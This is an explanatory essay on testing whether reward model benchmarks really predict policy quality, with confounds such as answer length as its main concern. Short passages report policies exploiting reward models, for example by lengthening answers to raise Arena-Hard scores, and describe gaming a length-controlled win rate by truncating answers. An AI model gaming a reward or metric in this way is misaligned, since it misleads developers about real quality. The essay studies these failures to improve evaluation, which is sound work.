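A partial correlation is what remains of the correlation between two measures after removing whatever a third measure explains in each. For a validation study, this takes one more number per reward model, $s$, such as how much longer its policy's answers are than the starting policy's. If $X$ is the benchmark score and $Y$ the outcome, then

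$$r_{XY\cdot s} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{Xs}\,r_{Ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Xs}^2)(1-r_{Ys}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that style accounts for. The denominator rescales the rest relative to the variance that style does not explain.

In the earlier invented example, benchmark A loaded on quality and style, benchmark B loaded only on quality, and their correlations with the outcome were 0.72 and 0.40. The formula gives (0.72 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.571 = 0.53 for A and 0.40/0.714 = 0.56 for B, so B now ranks above A. B's correlation rises because style had only added noise to the outcome that B was used to predict.

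If the correlation survives controlling for the measured confound, that confound does not explain it. Preference Proxy Evaluations found that controlling for a measure of length preference barely changed its result. If the correlation falls to near zero, the benchmark predicts little beyond the confound. Real studies cannot make fine distinctions this way. With 17 reward models, the 95% confidence interval around B's 0.56 runs from 0.09 to 0.83, which is too wide to distinguish it from A's 0.53. The useful result is that A no longer has a large lead.

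Controlling for a confound works poorly when the confound is badly measured. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates 120 days of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. An analyst with only the ratings would wrongly conclude that ice cream sales help predict drownings even after accounting for heat.

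Length has the same problem when it is used to measure style as a whole. Token counts are exact, but they leave out tone and formatting. If length captures half of the variance in style, A's partial correlation is 0.65 and B's is 0.46, so A still looks much better. B looks better only when the measure captures about 94% or more of the variance.

*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the spurious correlation left after adjusting for a confound grows steadily as the measure of the confound gets worse. A larger sample only makes this correlation more significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings, with 120 observations, tests at the 5% level found a nonexistent effect 20% of the time when the reliability of the measures was 0.4, and 9% of the time when it was 0.8. With 30,000 observations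 and weaker correlations, the rates were 76% and 25%. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that account for measurement error, which can also show how unreliable the measure would have to be to explain away a result.

### Baselines that read only the confound

A simpler test uses a fake reward model that scores responses only by the confound. If the confound is length, the score is the number of tokens. Researchers run the fake model on the benchmark like any other reward model, then use it for best-of-n or training and measure the outcome. The benchmark fails if the fake model ranks among the real ones, and the outcome measure fails if the fake model's policy does as well as the real models' policies.

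A length-only baseline beat three of nine real reward models on the human-preference set of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on length alone, and these did as well with simulated annotators as policies trained with real reward models. Nobody seems to have run one length-only baseline through both a reward model benchmark and a downstream evaluation in the same study, which would show most directly how much of the correlation between them length can produce.

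A single accuracy figure can hide a reward model's reliance on a confound such as length. In the data used by *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. A model that always picks the longer answer would get all of those pairs right and none of the rest, for an unremarkable overall accuracy of 58%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups, as RM-Bench does with its easy and hard accuracies, exposes this reliance.

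The length baseline has to include both a longest-answer rule and a shortest-answer rule. The *BiasReducer* test set contains only Arena votes in which the longer answer lost, so the longest-answer rule scores 0% on it and the shortest-answer rule scores 100%. The test set needs a matching set in which the longer answer won.

Researchers can also search for confounds they had not thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for surface features that predict a dataset's labels. In the part of RewardBench 2 about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features were not words, and length and formatting were mostly associated with rejected answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The program can miss features that nobody has written a rule for, so finding no significant features does not prove that a dataset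 has no shortcuts.

Matching pairs for length does not remove other shortcuts. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (2026) used baselines that ignored the content to examine a benchmark in which models choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. It concluded that the benchmark conflates accuracy about the video with a preference for the model that wrote the description, and its findings also held for pairs of similar length.

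### Changing one thing at a time

If a reward model's correlation with a downstream evaluation depends on a confound they share, the correlation should weaken when researchers remove that confound and change nothing else. The easiest change is to have a different language model grade the same policy answers.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with two reward models, one that had learned from people's written comments and one that had learned only from which answer was right. Four judges from different companies then compared the resulting policies on Arena-Hard prompts. The policy trained with the comment-based reward model won by an average margin of 12.9% and wrote shorter answers, so neither one judge's preferences nor a general bias toward longer answers explains its lead. *Quality Determines Direction,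 Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) checks for both confounds by regrading the same answers with a second judge and recalculating the scores with length control. Its proposed method kept its advantage over two rival ways of controlling length.

A result that holds with a second judge does not depend on the first, but it may still reflect tastes the two share. Four of the five judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred Markdown. The most informative second judge is one known to lack the suspected bias. In the same tests, GPT-4o chose the Markdown version 53% of the time on pairs where people chose it 57% of the time, so for formatting it would be a better second judge than another Gemini model.

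Researchers can also keep the same judge but compare only answers matched on a confound such as length. To check whether longer answers explained its reward model's advantage, *reWordBench* (2025) kept only prompts where the two policies' answers differed by at most three tokens. The reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings. But each setting had only 100 to 250 prompts left, which gives a margin of error of six to ten points, so even the 58% is not clearly above 50%. Matching also selects prompts on which both policies write about the same amount, and these prompts may be unusual.

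Grouping prompts by relative answer length keeps more data than discarding some of them, but the resulting score can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues averaged two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it was shorter. Truncating GPT-4's bad answers raised this average by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points for their regression.

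Another test checks for overlap between the benchmark's questions and those used to measure the outcome. Researchers repeat the outcome measurement on questions of the same type from a source the benchmark did not use. If the correlation persists, the benchmark predicts more than skill on its own questions. A drop could mean that the old questions had inflated the correlation or that the new ones require different skills, so the new set should match the old one in subject and difficulty.

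The strongest experiment adds a known bias to the reward models. A researcher could make four copies of one preference dataset, relabel 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs so that the longer answer counts as better, and train a reward model on each copy, keeping everything else the same. If the benchmark scores and the downstream outcomes both fall as the bias grows, both measures can detect the damage. If both rise, they share the length bias, and their high correlation across the four models will reflect that bias rather than quality. If only one rises, that measure has the bias.

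The nearest published case is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where researchers trained a policy with reward models of different sizes. The 7-billion-parameter reward model improved Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable and scored best under style control. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a competition maths test, but code results differed by less than 1%. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a higher Arena-Hard score. Because the reward models differed in size, and so probably in general ability, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length bias.

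### Several qualities, several methods

Each test so far requires a suspected confound. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that can reveal a shared method effect without identifying its cause. They measure at least two traits with at least two methods each and correlate every pair of measures. If the measures reflect their traits, two measures of the same trait should agree more than measures of different traits.

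For reward models, the traits could be helpfulness and correctness, and the methods could be human votes, an LLM judge and checkable tasks. Voters and the judge would answer a separate question about each trait. Maths problems would measure correctness, and scripts that check instruction-following would be a crude measure of helpfulness. Each policy would then have six scores. The correlations below are invented.

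| | Votes, helpful | Votes, correct | Judge, helpful | Judge, correct | Tasks, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, correct | 0.52 | | | | |
| Judge, helpful | 0.61 | 0.37 | | | |
| Judge, correct | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.47 | | |
| Tasks, helpful | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.06 | |
| Tasks, correct | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The same trait measured by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. For helpfulness, these values are 0.61, 0.42 and 0.42, and for correctness 0.45, 0.16 and 0.24.
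2. Each of these values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Votes and judge pass on correctness, because 0.45 is higher than 0.35 and 0.37.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Votes and judge fail on correctness, because votes on correctness correlate 0.52 with votes on helpfulness, and the judge's two scores correlate 0.47.
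4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. This takes at least three traits, so the small table cannot test it.

A researcher who had only the votes and the judge's grades for correctness would see a correlation of 0.45 and might call the judge validated. The full table makes that conclusion doubtful, because neither the votes nor the grades agree much with results on the maths problems. In the factor model that generated these numbers, only 0.06 of the 0.45 comes from correctness, and 0.39 comes from tastes that voters and the judge share. A researcher can add the benchmark to the table as a fourth method, with one section for each trait. Its correctness section should then predict maths results better than instruction following. Malik and colleagues published part of such a table when they correlated each section of RewardBench 2 with each downstream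 task.

Measures often fail in Campbell and Fiske's own examples. In a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, three subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no better than they did with subtests of ordinary mental ability, so the test apparently measured nothing distinct. A recent AI example shows a milder form of the same weakness. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to language models that play users with set personalities. In 360 tests, 99% passed the first criterion, 79% the second and 71% the third, and only 68% passed all three. A study that stopped after the first criterion, as most validations of reward benchmarks do, would have found almost nothing wrong.

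The methods being compared should be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows only that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it is valid. When GPT-4 Turbo both labels the benchmark and grades the outcome, agreement between the two falls close to the reliability end.

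Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the matrix's raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error and that its original criteria came without significance tests. Their updated version estimates error-free correlations and tests each criterion formally, and they demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people. Validation studies with nine or 17 trained policies are far too small for this method, but best-of-n with a hundred reward models might support a rough version.

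### Simulated gold rewards

All these tests work around the lack of a perfect outcome measure. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed the problem by choosing the truth themselves. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each.
2. They declared one of the ten to be the *gold* reward model, whose scores count as true quality.
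3. They measured how often each of the other nine agreed with the gold model on pairs of answers to RewardBench prompts.
4. They used each of the nine for best-of-n and PPO, scored the resulting answers with the gold model, and divided the gain by what a policy trained directly on the gold model had achieved.
5. They repeated this with each reward model as the gold one, which gave 90 combinations.

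The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The labels and the outcome were both free of error and used the same prompts, so accuracy predicts PPO results imperfectly even under ideal conditions. As a rough guide, if a study with an imperfect outcome reports a much higher correlation for PPO, part of that correlation may come from an unusually wide range of reward models or from shared errors.

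The simulation also isolates the effect of fresh prompts, because GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the benchmark's prompts while the outcome prompts stayed the same. For PPO, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcomes weakened steadily as that share grew. Rewording had less effect with best-of-n. The correlation also varied by subject. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths pairs correlated with maths results at 0.61, but accuracy on chat pairs did so at only 0.29. With PPO, even accuracy on maths pairs correlated with maths results at just 0.15.

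Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. Their integral simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the share of each extra point of reward that reflects real quality. At 75% accuracy, $d$ is 0.5, so half of the apparent improvement is real. At 65% it is only about 0.21. If noise were the only error, accuracy would determine $d$ completely. But several of their reward models fell far from this curve, and some with similar accuracy led to very different results. Their errors must have had some structure that policies could exploit.

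The method's weak point is the gold model, a language model that outputs a score, because nobody knows whether its scores resemble human judgments of quality. The other nine models started from the same model as the gold one, were trained on mostly the same data, and differ from it because of random label flips. Real reward models make systematic errors, such as overrating length, which Wen and colleagues did not simulate. A simulation can therefore show that a test works when its assumptions hold, but not that a benchmark agrees with human judgment.

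A researcher could check tests such as partial correlation by adding a length bonus to the gold scores, treating the sum as the flawed outcome, and seeing whether the test recovers the ranking that the unbiased gold scores give.

### When length is part of quality

Partial correlation, length matching and length control all try to remove the effect of length. This is right if length is a *confounder* that raises both scores without making the answers better. But training on a good reward model may also lead a policy to explain more, and people may value the fuller explanations. Length is then a *mediator*, one of the ways the reward model improves the answers, and removing its effect also removes a real difference in quality.

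Zoh and colleagues show that a confounder and a mediator can produce identical correlations and call for the same statistical test, so the data alone are not enough to distinguish them. Suppose that, for benchmarks A and B, target quality combines what the earlier example called quality, with a weight of 0.8, and the fuller style, with a weight of 0.6. A then correlates 0.84 with target quality and B only 0.64, so A is the better benchmark. Yet the benchmark and outcome scores are unchanged, so the partial correlations, 0.53 for A and 0.56 for B, still favour B. A is the better benchmark whenever style makes up more than a tenth of the variance in target quality.

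In some settings, there is strong reason to treat length as part of quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare answers of deliberately different quality, and in its original comparisons the longer answer was the better one 99.3% of the time. People also seem to value length more when it is needed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that length counted for more when the user's prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial, both cases where a short answer may leave something out.

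But people and judges also reward length that adds nothing, which can be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared votes on answers to clinical cases with scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The winning answers were longer, and models that scored higher on preference scored lower on safety. The relationship held for both short and long case descriptions. A developer who didn't control for length would have credited these models with a quality that the safety scores did not support.

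Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator". They accept that it lies on the path from model to preference, but judge that it should not count. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about questionnaires, where a response habit that one researcher wants to exclude may be the trait that another wants to measure.

Experiments can narrow the disagreement. Running an outcome measure on padded and truncated answers, as Soumik did with LLM judges, shows whether it rewards padding or completeness. Controlling for length will do harm if the measure rewards only completeness, but a correction is justified if it rewards padding, ideally one that targets padding alone. Changing the answers directly still leaves some doubt. JudgmentBench had annotators compare pairs again after changing the answers' lengths, but acknowledges that it still could not separate length bias from quality, because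 rewriting an answer to a new length may change more than its length.

Until a study has such evidence, its authors should report the validation correlation with and without controlling for length. If the benchmark beats its rivals both ways, whether to control for length matters little. If the ranking changes, the conclusion depends on what the authors count as a good answer, and they should state their definition.

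### Defining the target before measuring it

Several recent frameworks for evaluating AI begin by defining what is to be measured. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes one from 2025 that separates a loose background concept, a precise version of the concept, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting scores. For a reward benchmark, the background concept might be "a good answer" and the precise version "accurate, complete and no longer than the question needs". Under this definition, completeness is part of quality and padding is not, so researchers can choose controls based on the definition rather than on which correction gives a more favorable correlation.

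*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of contamination and deficiency, the same two faults that personnel psychologists warn of, and gives verbosity as an example of contamination. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that agreement between indicators counts as evidence only if researchers can explain why each one measures the intended property.

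A 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues separates criterion validity, meaning correlation with an established standard, from construct, content, external and consequential validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied this framework to tests of dangerous AI behaviour but left out criterion validity, because no gold standard exists for what those tests measure. Reward benchmarks have a similar problem, since neither Arena nor AlpacaEval is an established standard for quality. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets a harder test, which is whether the score predicts performance in deployment. No benchmark validation discussed so far has measured this.

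The frameworks are mainly checklists. They help researchers notice that a study is missing a kind of evidence, but they do not supply the evidence or specify how much is enough.

### Blinded expert grading

Experts can provide some of the missing evidence if they grade against a written definition of quality. A researcher collects answers to new prompts from the policies, shuffles them, and hides which reward model produced which policy. At least two experts then separately grade each answer for accuracy and completeness before recording an overall preference. The sample should include prompts on which the benchmark and the outcome agree, because an error they share would not show up as a disagreement. If the experts rank the policies in the same order as the outcome measure, a shared confound becomes a less likely explanation.

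Blinding hides an answer's source but not its length or tone, so experts may share the voters' tastes in both. Grading each quality separately helps, as the clinical study suggests, because the answer preferred overall can be the less safe one.

Experts also make many mistakes. In JudgmentBench, they preferred the better answer in only 66.9% of comparisons, and always picking the longer answer would have been far more accurate. Their accuracy did not vary significantly with the size of the length gap. For medical images, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests using several readers per case and testing in the intended setting.

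Cost also limits expert grading. Even the gap between the best and worst policies in the Preference Proxy Evaluations experiment, a 56% win rate, would take about 540 comparisons to detect with 80% probability, and ordering all nine policies would take thousands. Expert grading is therefore more realistic for comparing a few policies that differ substantially, or for checking a cheaper measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings to check a cheaper measure. People rated 300 samples, LLM judges rated everything, and the human ratings took priority because the judges might share biases with the models they rated.

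*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that validation should not favour human judgment over AI judgment, since both are fallible. Human grades are useful because others can check them against the stated criterion, and disagreements can reveal that the criterion is vague. If two experts disagree about whether a long answer is thorough or padded, the definition of quality needs clarifying before anyone collects more grades.

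### Matching the test to the overlap

The table lists possible overlaps between a benchmark and its outcome measure, the most useful test for each, and the strongest claim that passing the test supports.

| Overlap found | Test to run | Claim allowed if the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both may reward length or formatting | Length-only baseline in both columns, then partial correlation with and without the control | The benchmark predicts the outcome beyond the style features measured |
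| The same LLM judge labels and grades | Regrade the stored answers with a judge that lacks the suspected bias | The benchmark predicts more than one judge's preferences |
| The same questions | Repeat the outcome on new questions of the same type | The benchmark predicts results on unfamiliar questions of that type |
| The same voters | Blinded grading by other people against a written definition | The benchmark predicts quality as those graders define it |
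| The same model family | Train a policy from another family | The benchmark is useful for both families |
| The same rubric or reference answer | Grade with a second rubric written independently | The benchmark predicts quality beyond one list of requirements |
| A shared bias that nobody has identified | Multitrait-multimethod matrix with a checkable method | The benchmark measures something specific to the trait |
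| Reward models that differ mostly in training data or size | Train reward models that differ only in one known bias | The benchmark detects that bias |
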